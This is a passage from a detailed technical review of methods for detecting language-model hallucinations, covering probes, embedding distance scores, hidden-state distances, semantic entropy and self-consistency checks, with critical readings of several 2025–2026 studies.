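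"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence target t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A correct answer earns one point and abstaining earns zero, so answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds t. With a target of 75%, a wrong answer loses three points (the paper prints two, which doesn't match its formula). Answering with a 60% chance of being right would then lose 0.6 points on average, while answering with an 80% chance would gain 0.2.

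Kalai and colleagues prove the link between generation and classification for a simplified setting, in which the training text contains no errors and every response is right, wrong or an abstention. Their claim about grading is a plausible argument about incentives. They show that common benchmarks reward guessing, but they don't measure how much changing the grading would reduce hallucinations.

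The theory also allows for a check that uses more than the text. A model that guesses a birthday may give each date a probability of only 1/365, so a check of its internal computations could detect that the answer is a guess even though the text looks normal. A confident error such as the Obama sentence is harder to detect.

### Separating associations from guesses

To study the two situations separately, Cheang and colleagues tested whether a wrong answer depended on the person in the question. They used Wikidata, a public database, to create 12,293 prompts about people's fathers, mothers, spouses and birth dates. A typical prompt was "The name of the father of [person] is". They had two open models, LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B, complete each prompt by always choosing the most probable next token.

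Their test relies on earlier research into how models recall facts. The early layers build up information about a person in the hidden states at the person's name. The middle layers carry this information to the last token of the prompt through attention, which lets the computation at one token use the hidden states of earlier tokens. The upper layers then turn it into an answer.

For each wrong answer, Cheang and colleagues proceeded as follows:

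1. They recorded the model's probabilities for the next token.
2. They blocked attention to the person's name and recorded the probabilities again.
3. They measured the difference between the two sets of probabilities with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the sets are identical and grows as they differ.
4. They compared this difference with the average for the model's correct answers.

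If the difference was above that average, they called the error associated, because the answer depended strongly on the person. Otherwise they called it unassociated. In the earlier examples, "Chicago" should lose much of its probability when the model can't use Obama's name, but the probability of "Portland" should change little when the model can't use the name of someone it has no information about.

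LLaMA-3-8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors. Associated errors made up 16% of all its errors, compared with 14% for Mistral-7B.

These shares depend on the threshold. Because the threshold is an average, some correct answers fall below it, and an error that relied on the person's name as much as those answers did would count as unassociated. A lower threshold would reclassify some unassociated errors as associated.

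The share of associated errors also depends on whom the prompt is about. Cheang and colleagues sorted the people in their prompts into three groups by Wikipedia page views. This table gives the results for LLaMA-3-8B in the least and most popular groups.

| Popularity of the person | Correct | Associated error | Unassociated error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 5% | 1% | 94% |
| Highest | 52% | 14% | 34% |

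About one error in a hundred was associated in the least popular group, compared with nearly three in ten in the most popular group. For users who mostly ask about well-known people, the share of errors that are associated may therefore be higher than the overall 16%. The model is also right more often about well-known people, which gives users more reason to trust its answers.

### How the hidden states overlap

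Associated errors had almost the same internal signs as correct answers. When Cheang and colleagues changed the hidden states at the person's name or at the last token, either change strongly affected the output for both correct answers and associated errors. Unassociated errors depended much less on the person's name. These tests are useful because the researchers had used attention to define the groups, so similar attention alone would prove little.

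In the early layers, the hidden states at the last token had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 across prompts within each group. By layer 25 of LLaMA-3-8B, the similarity had fallen to about 0.2 among correct answers and among associated errors, but only to about 0.5 among unassociated errors. Information about a particular person seems to make the states for different people less similar. Without that information, the states mostly reflect the wording of the prompt, which was the same for many people.

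As a result, the unassociated errors formed a separate cluster, while the associated errors were scattered among the correct answers. Cheang and colleagues confirmed this with the silhouette coefficient, which is near 1 for well-separated groups and near 0 for overlapping ones. It was 0.397 for unassociated errors and correct answers, and 0.002 for associated errors and correct answers.

They then trained probes, which are small classifiers that learn from labeled hidden states or other internal features. They trained each probe on 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 errors of one type, and tested it on 200 new examples of each. The table gives the AUROC for these probes on LLaMA-3-8B, together with two simple scores.

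| Signal | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token's hidden state | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probe on the hidden state at the person's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Probe on attention to the person's name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the person | 0.48 | 0.87 |

Answer probability detected unassociated errors well but detected associated errors no better than chance. The best probe detected associated errors somewhat better than answer probability did, but not well enough to be very useful. At its middle threshold, it caught 60% of associated errors and flagged 32% of correct answers. The corresponding probe for unassociated errors caught 87% of them and flagged 7.5% of correct answers. Results were similar for Mistral-7B, where the probe that used the last token had an AUROC of 0.63 for associated errors and 0.92 for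 unassociated errors.

Even the figure of 0.69 may partly reflect how Cheang and colleagues defined the groups. Every associated error depended more than average on the person's name, but many correct answers depended on it less. If half of the correct answers fell below that average and the rest were distributed like the associated errors, the measured dependence alone would separate the groups with an AUROC of 0.75, without any information about truth. A probe may have picked up some of this difference.

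These results are evidence about distribution-based checks, but they don't set a strict limit on them. If a probe trained on labelled errors struggles to find associated ones, a distance score computed from the same hidden states will probably struggle too. But an AUROC of 0.69 only shows that the total variation distance is at least about 0.21, so a different score could use structure that the probes missed.

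The overlap also makes it harder to teach a model to abstain. Cheang and colleagues trained LLaMA-3-8B to refuse questions on which it had made unassociated errors while keeping its correct answers. It then refused 82% of new questions that had led to unassociated errors, 28% of those that had led to associated errors, and 29.5% of those it had previously answered correctly. When they trained it on associated errors instead, it refused 33% of new questions of that type. So the abstention that Kalai and colleagues recommend may be easier to teach for missing facts than for misleading associations.

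All of this evidence comes from two small models completing short factual prompts. Cheang and colleagues did not test long answers, commercial models or models that reason before they answer, and the mix of errors could differ in any of these cases.

### Confident errors on questions the model can answer

Some wrong answers are semantic illusions, which are errors on questions the model can answer correctly in other contexts. Lack of knowledge therefore can't explain them. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak et al., 2025) examines how often models from the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families make such errors with high certainty.

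The researchers first asked each model questions from two public collections, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, six times each. The model chose the most probable token at every step for one response and chose tokens with some randomness for the other five. They counted an answer as known only if all six responses matched the answer key.

They then asked the known questions again with different introductions. One sounded like a child asking for help with a school project. Another, written with deliberate spelling mistakes, described two students who needed only a passing grade. They counted a wrong answer after one of these introductions as an error despite knowledge.

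*HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by many of the same researchers, used the same test of knowledge with a wider range of introductions. Llama-3.1-8B answered 66.0% of the TriviaQA questions correctly all six times and 30.6% incorrectly all six times, so few questions got a mix of right and wrong answers. Six matching answers to one wording show that the model answers reliably with that wording, but they are not six independent confirmations.

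The follow-up study used steering to test whether the correct answers were available inside the models. The researchers calculated the average difference between the internal vectors for correct and wrong answers, then added this difference to the model's vectors while it answered. On TriviaQA, this corrected 13% to 21% of errors on known questions, compared with 5% to 7% of errors on questions the model had always got wrong. The added vector is the same for every question, so it can't supply the answer to a particular one. The gap in correction rates therefore supports the distinction between known and unknown questions, although most errors on known questions remained.

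In *HACK*, models answered between about 4% and 14% of known questions incorrectly, depending on the model, collection and introduction. Llama-3.1-8B normally named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but it answered "Arctic fox" when instructed to be truthful and accurate. The instruction may not have been the only cause, because the prompts also contained different example questions from those in the knowledge test.

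### How certain the errors were

Both studies measured certainty using the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between that probability and the next highest one, and semantic entropy, which measures how much repeated answers differ in meaning. For each measure, they chose the threshold that minimised the total number of wrong answers above it and correct answers below it.

They calculated this threshold from equal numbers of correct and wrong answers. This made the test stricter, because correct answers are much more common in practice, and the natural proportions would have lowered the threshold and counted more errors as certain. Still, unless the measure separates correct and wrong answers perfectly, any threshold will leave some errors above it or some correct answers below it, so it is unsurprising that some errors counted as certain.

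The first study found that between 10% and 40% of errors on known questions were above the threshold. In the follow-up, the range was 9% to 43%, depending on the model, question set and certainty measure. These are percentages of the errors a model made despite passing the knowledge test. They exclude correct answers and errors on unknown questions, although one caption in *HACK* loosely describes the range as a share of "hallucination outputs".

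Errors made with certainty are much rarer as a share of all known questions. Mistral-7B answered 4.9% of its known TriviaQA questions incorrectly after realistic introductions, and 17.6% of such errors were certain by the probability measure. These figures suggest that the model made a certain error on a little under 1% of known questions. The same calculation gives about 3.6% for Natural Questions. Both estimates are rough because the error rate and the share of errors that were certain come from slightly different sets of introductions.

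An answer described as "certain" can have a fairly modest probability. In the first study's examples, the probability of the wrong answer ranges from 0.31 for a Gemma base model to 0.99 for a version of Mistral trained to follow instructions. Instruction training seems to raise the probability a model assigns to its wrong answers. About a fifth of the base Mistral model's errors on known questions had a probability of at least 0.5, while about a fifth of the instruction-trained model's errors reached 0.9. Errors from the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model had about the same certainty as those from the 9-billion version.

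The first study prints six examples of certain errors, but two of them are probably correct answers. One question asks for the measure of the number of different species in an area. The model answered "species richness", which is the standard term, but the study counted only "biodiversity" as correct. Another question asks who played the mother in *Lost in Space*. The study accepted June Lockhart, from the 1960s series, and rejected Molly Parker, who played the role in the 2018 remake.

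Simhi and colleagues tried to avoid counting correct answers as errors by discarding answers that resembled the expected one, but this can't identify a second correct answer that is worded differently. In the follow-up, they reviewed forty randomly chosen errors by hand and found that one was essentially correct.

The certain errors recurred on the same questions more often than chance would predict. For the Llama base model on TriviaQA, 27% of the questions with a certain error after either the child's introduction or the Alice and Bob introduction had one after both. Equally large random selections of errors overlapped by less than 4%. The least certain errors overlapped by 18%, which is also more than random, so certainty explains only part of this consistency.

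Methods that make a model abstain when its certainty is low have difficulty with errors the model makes with high certainty. In *HACK*, such methods worked well on errors in general but much less well on high-certainty errors, which is partly true by definition. A probe trained on hidden states performed almost as well on high-certainty errors as on the others, so the hidden states contained some information about these errors that the certainty scores did not use. However, training the probe required labelled errors.

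In one of the clearer examples, the instruction-trained Mistral model named J.K. Rowling as the publisher of *Harry Potter and the Prisoner of Azkaban* with a probability of 0.99, although it had named Scholastic in the knowledge test. This resembles the errors caused by associations, since Rowling wrote the book and her name is strongly associated with it. Simhi and colleagues did not block attention to the book's title, and Cheang and colleagues did not test whether their models could answer correctly with different wording, so it is unclear how many errors are both caused by associations and made by models that can give the correct answer.

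## How well distance scores separate true from false text

Published results for distance scores on text vary widely. In some tests the scores separate correct and wrong answers perfectly, and in others the wrong answers look more normal than the correct ones. Much of this variation comes from how the wrong answers were produced. Experimenters can create synthetic errors, for example by swapping answers between questions or instructing a language model to write something false. Operators need to catch organic errors, which a model makes by itself during an ordinary task.

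### Swapped answers

Sinha (2025), in *The Semantic Illusion*, tested whether text embeddings can check retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds documents relevant to a question and a language model answers from them. A response is correct here if it is faithful to the documents. The documents take the place of the reference population, and the simplest score is one minus the response's cosine similarity to the closest document:

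s(r) = 1 − max over d of cos(r, d)

Sinha averaged this score with two others. One finds the least-supported sentence in the response, using a natural language inference (NLI) model, a classifier that estimates whether one text follows from another. The other is the share of the response's content words that resemble nothing in the documents.

For each of four test collections, Sinha scored a set of hallucinated responses and chose a threshold that would catch about 95% of them.

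| Collection | Source of the wrong responses | Catch rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | swapped from other questions | 95.8% | 0% |
| WikiBio | GPT-3's own errors in biographies | 96.5% | 50% |
| RAGTruth | six models' own errors when working from documents | 94.5% | 88% |
| HaluEval | false answers that ChatGPT wrote on request | 94.5% | 100% |

Correct answers in the first collection had an average score of 0.11 and swapped answers 0.49, with standard deviations of 0.03 or less, so the two groups did not overlap. Sinha took the swapped answers from questions on similar topics, so they were not absurd. But the document contains the correct answer, often word for word, and usually doesn't contain the answer to a different question.

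Suppose the document is an article about the Danube and the question is where the river ends. The correct answer, "the Black Sea", matches the article. A swapped answer such as "Lake Victoria" doesn't, although it is also a body of water. A model that misread the article might answer "Belgrade", which appears in the article, so it could easily pass a similarity check.

In the capital-city quiz, a check that received only the answers could not detect swapped answers. When the check also receives the source, swaps are among the easiest errors to detect. A good result on swapped answers therefore mostly shows that the check can match an answer to its document.

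Sinha describes the wrong responses in the other three collections as real hallucinations, but this is true only of WikiBio and RAGTruth, where people marked errors that models had made on their own. HaluEval's false answers are also synthetic, though ChatGPT wrote each one for its question, so they are much more plausible than swaps.

### How much of a response is wrong

Organic errors are often a small part of a long response. Agnimo and colleagues also used RAGTruth, and measured how much of each response the human annotators had marked as unsupported. Their data cover 5,877 responses from three models, averaging about 194 tokens each. Annotators found at least one error in 3,625 of them. The marked passages made up less than a tenth of the tokens in 55% of those 3,625 responses, and a quarter or more in only 10%.

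A swapped answer is entirely wrong, so its whole embedding reflects the error, whereas the embedding of a summary with one wrong date mostly reflects the correct sentences. This probably explains part of the difference between the 0% and 88% false positive rates, and is a reason to check long responses one claim at a time.

### How reliable the false positive rates are

*The Semantic Illusion* is the work of one independent researcher, and some of its figures rest on few examples. In the RAGTruth test, the check wrongly flagged 57 of 65 faithful responses. The 95% confidence interval for this false positive rate runs from 77% to 95%, and even the low end is poor. The WikiBio figure is much less certain because only around 19 of the 238 biographies were correct. The check's accuracy of 91.6% on this collection is about the same as flagging every biography would achieve, since about 92% of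 them contained errors.

At the thresholds Sinha tested on HaluEval, the check did worse than chance: it flagged a larger share of the correct answers than of the false ones, while a random check would flag both at the same rate. At one threshold it caught 81% of the false answers and flagged 90% of the correct ones. At another it caught about 67% of the false answers and flagged roughly 78% of the correct ones. Yet the false answers had a higher average score, 0.332 against 0.302, so the check must do better than chance at some higher threshold, where it would catch fewer errors. The 100% figure therefore applies when the threshold is set to catch nearly every false answer, and it doesn't show that the scores contain no information.

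Hallucinations scored higher on average than correct responses in both collections, at 0.162 to 0.066 on WikiBio and 0.332 to 0.302 on HaluEval. These averages don't support Sinha's further claim that the direction reverses on HaluEval. The gap was larger on WikiBio, which fits Sinha's reading of 30 examples from each collection. In WikiBio, 73% of the errors were invented facts with no basis in the source, while 87% of those in HaluEval were subtle rewordings or inferences.

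Sinha concludes from this contrast that embedding checks will become less effective as training on human feedback makes models' errors more plausible. The data can't establish that, because the two collections differ in much more than the models' training. GPT-3 wrote its biographies in ordinary use, whereas ChatGPT was asked to write false answers.

Stronger embeddings did not help. The false positive rate on HaluEval was still 100% with a large commercial embedding model from OpenAI, and it was 99% with a model that reads the response and the document together. A combination of two NLI models did better, flagging 57% of correct answers while catching 93% of false ones.

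To test whether the HaluEval errors are detectable at all, Sinha asked GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, for a one-word verdict on each of 200 responses, supplied with their documents. The model flagged 67% of the false responses and 7% of the correct ones (an appendix gives 11%). It flagged far fewer correct responses than the embedding score does at the same catch rate, so the texts do contain evidence of the errors.

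### Opposite results on the same collection

Marín (2026), in *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs*, also tested embeddings on HaluEval and got a very different result. The cosine similarity between question and answer separated correct from false answers with an AUROC of 0.941.

Sinha compared each answer with the source document, while Marín compared it with the question. The two studies also reported different measures. If the scores of correct and false answers formed two bell curves of equal width, a check with an AUROC of 0.941 would still flag about 29% of correct answers when set to catch 95% of false ones. The strict threshold therefore explains some of the gap, but far from all of it.

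The form of the answers probably also matters. HaluEval's correct answers are often a bare name or short phrase, while its false ones are usually full sentences. In two of the four embedding models that Marín used for a closer comparison, the correct and false answers to the same question averaged a cosine similarity of only about 0.1. A score can separate texts this different without any information about their truth. A bare name has less in common with a long document than a full sentence does, which may be why Sinha's check flagged correct answers more readily than false ones.

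Marín reports that the correct answer was closer to the question than the false one in 88% to 97% of pairs. This is puzzling, because a full sentence usually repeats words from the question, so one would expect the false answers to be closer. It would be worth checking that the labels aren't reversed before relying on the figure of 0.941.

Marín proposes another score for systems that have a source document, the ratio of two angles between embeddings:

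SGI = angle(response, question) / angle(response, source)

The ratio divides a response's angle from the question by its angle from the source, so a response 60 degrees from the question and 50 degrees from the source has a ratio of 1.2. A ratio above 1 means the response is closer to the source, as expected if the model used it. A response that mostly restates the question should have a ratio below 1. On 10,000 HaluEval questions, the ratio averaged 1.18 for correct answers and 0.91 for false ones. Its average AUROC across five embedding models was 0.805, compared with 0.748 for an NLI model. The ratio is less accurate than plain similarity on this collection, but it is easier for an operator to interpret because a low value points to one particular failure, restating the question instead of using the source. It won't detect a response that uses the source but misreports a detail.

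### False answers written from memory

ChatGPT's false answers may carry traces of the instruction to write something false, and a detector could pick up those traces instead of the errors. To avoid this, Marín had a person without expert knowledge answer 212 questions from memory, on subjects including programming, finance and medicine. Marín paired the person's false answers with verified correct ones of similar length, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write plausible false answers to the same questions.

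The next table gives the range of results across four embedding models. The second column is the share of pairs in which the correct answer was closer to the question than the false one. Guessing would give 50%.

| Author of the false answers | Correct answer closer to the question | Similarity of correct and false answers |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (HaluEval) | 88–97% | 0.10–0.78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73–76% | 0.86–0.96 |
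| One person, from memory | 69–78% | 0.72–0.92 |

Distance scores lost about half of their advantage over guessing when the false answers resembled the correct ones more closely, whether a person or a model had written the false answers.

An operator should also expect worse results than these percentages. Each comparison uses a correct and a false answer to the same question, whereas a deployed check receives one answer and must either flag it or pass it. None of the answers are naturally occurring model errors. A person's mistakes from memory may resemble a model's, but Marín tested only one person, in English.

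The subject of the question made a large difference. In fields where answers follow a fixed pattern, such as programming, the correct answer was closer in 56.9% of pairs. In fields where answers explain how something works, the figure was 87.8%. Marín illustrates the two cases with these examples:

- *Same pattern, wrong content.* GROUP BY is a command in the database language SQL that collects rows sharing a value. A false answer says that it divides a query among several computers. It has the same structure as the correct answer and nearly the same vocabulary.
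- *Borrowed vocabulary.* CRISPR-Cas9 edits genes by cutting DNA. A false answer says that it corrects the folding of proteins. To explain this, the answer brings in terms such as "chaperones" that belong to a neighbouring subject, and they move its embedding away from that of the correct answer.

Errors are much easier to detect when they change the vocabulary than when they get a detail wrong within the right subject. Marín's example of the harder case is answering "Sydney" instead of "Canberra" when asked for the capital of Australia.

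In Marín's taxonomy, a false response is a confabulation if its embedding lies outside the region of plausible answers to the question, and a factual error within the frame if its embedding lies inside. Distance can therefore detect confabulations almost by definition. But the definitions don't establish how many of a model's errors are of each kind.

For errors of the first kind, Marín uses a score that is closer to an ordinary distribution-based check. Subtracting the question's embedding from the answer's gives the direction from question to answer. The score is the cosine similarity between this direction and the average direction for a reference population of correct question-answer pairs. An answer that lies in an unusual direction from its question gets a low score.

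This score did well on ExpertQA, a collection in which specialists judged 900 claims in their own fields. Its AUROC was about 0.70, compared with 0.45 for an NLI model. This is some of the better evidence for distance scores on text, because the test used expert judgements and the NLI model did worse than chance. However, the NLI model's AUROC was 0.13 higher on 102 sentences from the WikiBio biographies, and the two were about equal on 81 passages from a third collection.

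Marín attributes the WikiBio result to the collection's mix of invented content and wrong details, which its annotators labeled the same way. This may be right, but to confirm it, someone would have to sort the errors by kind without seeing their scores. Sinha, using a score that compares the text with its source, found the same collection easier than HaluEval. An invented award in a biography departs from the source, even though biographies often mention awards.

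Results on RAGTruth also suggest that invented content is not always the easiest to detect. Agnimo and colleagues separated responses that contradict the document from responses that add something it doesn't support. For each of three models, they tested 45 scores, most of them measures of uncertainty. The best AUROC was between 0.68 and 0.75 for contradictions and between 0.58 and 0.68 for unsupported additions. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the best score was chosen after the test and may have done well partly by chance, but contradictions were easier to detect for all three models.

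### Misconceptions that look more typical than the truth

TruthfulQA has 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, each with a true and a false answer. Marín used it to test cases where an answer is on the right subject but gets the details wrong.

| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| NLI model | 0.311 |
| Similarity of question and answer | 0.365 |
| Direction from question to answer | 0.535 |
| Classifier trained on labelled embeddings | 0.731 |

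The first two scores are well below 0.5, so they usually rate the false answers as better. A likely reason is that true answers often reject the premise of the question, which misconceptions accept. For example, someone who believes the myth about knuckle cracking can answer "What happens to people who crack their knuckles?" by reusing the question's words and saying that people who crack their knuckles get arthritis. A truthful answer has to explain that nothing much happens, in words that the question doesn't contain.

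An operator who knew this in advance could reverse the similarity score and get an AUROC of 0.635. But reversing it would make the check worse on collections where correct answers lie closer to the question, so the operator needs to know which kind of error to expect.

The score based on direction was close to chance, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.47 to 0.60. It rose slightly, to 0.579, when Marín computed the average direction from all the true answers, because this reference population included the answers being tested. That mistake can easily make a distance score look better than it is.

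The trained classifier did better than any distance score. Marín attributes this to style, since the true answers in TruthfulQA tend to be longer and more cautious than the false ones. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't separate style from truth because the two are correlated in this dataset. The result does show that the embeddings of true and false answers differ, since an AUROC of 0.731 requires a total variation distance of at least 0.27 between their distributions. Marín's claim that such errors are inseparable therefore applies only to scores based on angles, and he calls it a working hypothesis without a general proof.

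### Distances between hidden states

The hidden states of the model that wrote an answer may contain information that an embedding of the finished text lacks. Agnimo and colleagues tested distances between hidden states on four tasks:

- *RAGTruth.* The response must be faithful to the documents supplied.
- *PreciseWikiQA.* The model answers a short factual question without a source, and the answer must agree with Wikipedia.
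- *LongWiki.* The model writes a long answer, and the quality depends on how many of its claims Wikipedia supports.
- *NonExistentRefusal.* The question concerns something that doesn't exist, and a correct response rejects the premise.

The distance score for a response is the distance between the average of its tokens' hidden states and a Gaussian fitted to the task's training examples. The robust density score works the same way but first reduces the number of dimensions and limits the influence of outliers. For comparison, the last two rows of the table show two simple scores, the number of tokens in the response and the probability that the model gave to the whole response. All figures are average AUROCs for Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B.

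| Score | RAGTruth | PreciseWikiQA | LongWiki | NonExistentRefusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Robust density | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Length | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| Probability of the response | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.67 |

None of the distance scores was useful on any task. Agnimo and colleagues suggest that a hallucinated response comes from the same model as a correct one and needn't have an unusual representation. That would explain an AUROC near 0.5, as on PreciseWikiQA, but not one of 0.27, which means a response with an error was closer to the centre than a faithful one in almost three out of four comparisons.

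Length is a likely reason that distance scores rate responses with errors as more normal on RAGTruth. An average over 300 tokens varies less than an average over 30, so long responses tend to lie nearer the centre of the population. Long responses also have more room for mistakes. For Llama-2-13B, annotators found an error in 27% of the shortest fifth of responses and 85% of the longest fifth. Comparing distances among responses of similar length would show how much of the effect remains.

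Another problem is that each task had only 1,000 training examples, too few to reliably estimate the covariance matrix of hidden states with at least 4,096 entries. The results show a sign of this. Agnimo and colleagues built a combined score by averaging each response's percentile ranks among the training responses for Mahalanobis distance and average token probability. On all four tasks, the combined score had the same average AUROC, to two decimals, as token probability alone.

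Averaging two different rankings should normally change the result. The most likely explanation is that nearly every new response lay farther from the centre than all the training responses, so nearly all of them got the same distance percentile. This would happen if the Gaussian had fitted the training responses too closely. Overfitting can't be the only problem, though, because the robust density score uses fewer dimensions and did little better.

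The reference population may be the most serious weakness. Agnimo and colleagues fitted the distances to each task's training examples rather than to responses verified as correct, and the models made a great many errors on all four tasks. If the training responses were like the test responses, most of the reference population was wrong, so errors counted as normal.

The effect should be strongest on NonExistentRefusal, where correct responses were rarest, and the three models fit this pattern.

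| Model | Responses that accepted the false premise | AUROC of Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 96% | 0.18 |
| Mistral-7B | 94% | 0.26 |
| Llama-2-13B | 83% | 0.60 |

Llama-2-7B so rarely refused to describe things that don't exist that its correct responses were the outliers. Three models are too few to establish the pattern, and it didn't hold on PreciseWikiQA, where between 86% and 93% of the answers were wrong but the AUROC was still about 0.5.

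T3, by contrast, learned only from prompts that its builders considered safe. An operator who wants a reference population of correct answers has to check the answers first, and would have to discard about nine in ten of these models' answers on PreciseWikiQA.

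## Checks that compare repeated answers or learn from labelled errors

An operator can train a detector on the wrong answers discarded while building a reference population, since these are labelled errors. An operator without labels can ask the model the same question several times and compare the answers. Either method can catch errors that a distance score misses, because each uses information that the score doesn't.

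### Asking the same question several times

A language model can choose each token with some randomness instead of always taking the most probable one, so its answers to the same question may differ. If it has no information about the answer, its guesses should vary widely. SelfCheckGPT, which Potsawee Manakul, Adian Liusie and Mark Gales introduced in 2023, applies this idea to long responses. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) briefly describes the method as generating several responses to the same prompt and flagging sentences on which they disagree.

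Two answers can differ in wording but not in meaning, as "Portland" and "She was born in Portland" do. Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar therefore proposed semantic entropy in 2023, and developed it further with Jannik Kossen in 2024. The version in *HalluScan* (2026) works as follows:

1. Ask the model the question K times.
2. Use an NLI model to test pairs of answers, and put two answers in the same group if each follows from the other.
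3. Compute each group's share of the answers, p_k.
4. Compute the entropy of the groups, H = −Σ p_k log p_k.

Suppose a user asks a model ten times where Brenda Johnston was born, and it names Portland five times, Denver three times and Boston twice. With natural logarithms, the entropy is

H = −(0.5 log 0.5 + 0.3 log 0.3 + 0.2 log 0.2) = 1.03

The entropy of ten answers is highest, at 2.30, when no two agree. If the user asks where Obama was born and the model answers "Chicago" all ten times, the answers form one group with a share of 1, and the entropy is 0. Ten answers of "Honolulu", which is correct, would also score 0. Since no score can be lower, a threshold that flags the ten wrong answers also flags every other set of answers.

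*OpenHalDet* (2026) uses a variant that weights each answer by its likelihood under the model instead of counting answers, but ten identical answers still score zero.

The Beatles question has an even higher entropy of 1.39 if the model names each member equally often, though all four answers are correct.

The developers of semantic entropy claim only that it detects the subset of hallucinations they call confabulations, which are arbitrary errors that change from one attempt to the next. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* uses "confabulation" for nearly the opposite, an error that recurs however the user phrases the question. A claim that a method detects confabulations is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which definition is meant.

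### Errors that recur in every sample

A model sometimes gives the same wrong answer repeatedly. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave ten identical responses for about 12% of its hallucinations on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. The paper proposes training the model to give more varied answers when it is uncertain. That could expose some of these errors, but probably not wrong answers to which the model assigns nearly all its probability.

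Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, defined such errors precisely. They took the model's most probable response to a question and 15 more sampled with some randomness. When the most probable response was wrong, they called it a self-consistent error if all 16 responses had the same meaning and an inconsistent error otherwise. Another language model judged whether responses were correct, and its verdict differed from a person's in one of 300 cases.

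Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, the larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about the same number of self-consistent errors, or slightly more. A larger model was therefore wrong less often, but sampling could reveal a smaller share of its errors.

Tan and colleagues then tested four kinds of detector on four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using questions from TriviaQA and the science question set SciQ. The table shows each kind of detector's AUROC, averaged over the models and question sets.

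| Detector | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average log probability of the answer's tokens | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| The model's own judgement of whether its answer is true | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Semantic entropy of ten samples | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Probe trained on the other question set | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| The same, with a second model's hidden states | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Probe trained on the same question set | 0.81 | 0.91 |
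| The same, with a second model's hidden states | 0.86 | 0.94 |

The result for semantic entropy follows largely from the definitions, because an error that doesn't vary between samples can have the same entropy as a correct answer but has almost no chance of having higher entropy. The other detectors did not use repeated samples, so their lower scores are stronger evidence that self-consistent errors are also harder to detect from probabilities and hidden states.

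Reasoning before answering can also make errors more consistent. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, used two Qwen3 models that can answer either with or without a written chain of reasoning. Since the weights are the same in both modes, any difference must come from the mode. The models answered each of 1,171 problems eight times in each mode. Althoubi then measured how often two wrong answers to the same problem agree:

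C = Σ n_a(n_a − 1) / (n(n − 1))

Here n is the number of wrong answers and n_a is how many of them were a. If a model gets a problem wrong five times and gives the same wrong answer in four of them, C is 12/20, or 0.6.

Reasoning raised the average of C for both models on each of five benchmarks. On 500 mathematics problems, the average rose from 0.38 to 0.51 for the smaller model and from 0.30 to 0.49 for the larger one. It also rose on problems that both modes often got wrong, so the increase wasn't simply due to reasoning leaving only the hardest problems unsolved.

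The models were still more accurate with reasoning. The share of problems they answered correctly less than half the time fell from 37% to 14%. An operator who turns reasoning on can therefore expect fewer errors, but more agreement among those that remain. Other scores may also need rechecking, because in the smaller model a high answer probability indicated a correct answer without reasoning but an error with it.

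### How much agreement is worth

On difficult questions, agreement among repeated answers can provide almost no evidence that the majority answer is correct. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers that 53 people collected for a graduate course, asking each question 50 times. One question set, GPQA Diamond, contains graduate-level science questions with four options. On this set, the majority answer from OpenAI's gpt-4.1, released in 2025, was wrong 52% of the time, and it was still wrong 48% of the time when at least 80% of the model's answers to a question agreed.

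Agreement was more useful for a smaller model, gpt-4.1-mini, when the prompt asked it to reason step by step. Its majority answer was wrong in 42% of all cases and in 28% of those with at least 80% agreement. Ding also shuffled the options and found that part of the agreement came from a tendency to choose certain positions in the list.

The participants wrote their own prompts and did not record the exact model versions. Ding repeated part of the comparison on 48 questions, using known versions. The two models were equally accurate, but gpt-4.1's repeated answers matched each other more often, as in the larger dataset.

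More samples don't necessarily help, because a model may consistently prefer the same wrong answer. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, tested whether such a preference could explain the agreement among wrong answers. They estimated the preference from some runs of a question, simulated independent answers with that preference, and compared the simulated agreement with the agreement in other runs. For five open models, the simulation reproduced practically all of the agreement. For gpt-4.1, it reproduced 81% to 93% on GPQA Diamond and 59% to 78% on AIME, a mathematics competition.

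Suppose a model gives the wrong option B with a probability of 0.7 each time. Ten samples may not show a clear majority for B, but 1,000 almost certainly will. The extra samples give a more precise estimate of the model's preference, but they don't show whether B is correct. Agreement can still be useful for ranking answers when the model's preferences for correct answers are stronger, on average, than its preferences for wrong ones, and Zhang and colleagues report AUROCs from 0.61 to 0.85.

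A medical case study, *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026), found that more consistent models were more vulnerable to clinician-confirmed mistakes, even when benchmark performance was the same. The study defined consistency as applying a concept the same way across related prompts, rather than repeating the same answer.

Asking the question in different words may expose self-consistent errors that are also semantic illusions, but it won't expose an error that appears under every wording.

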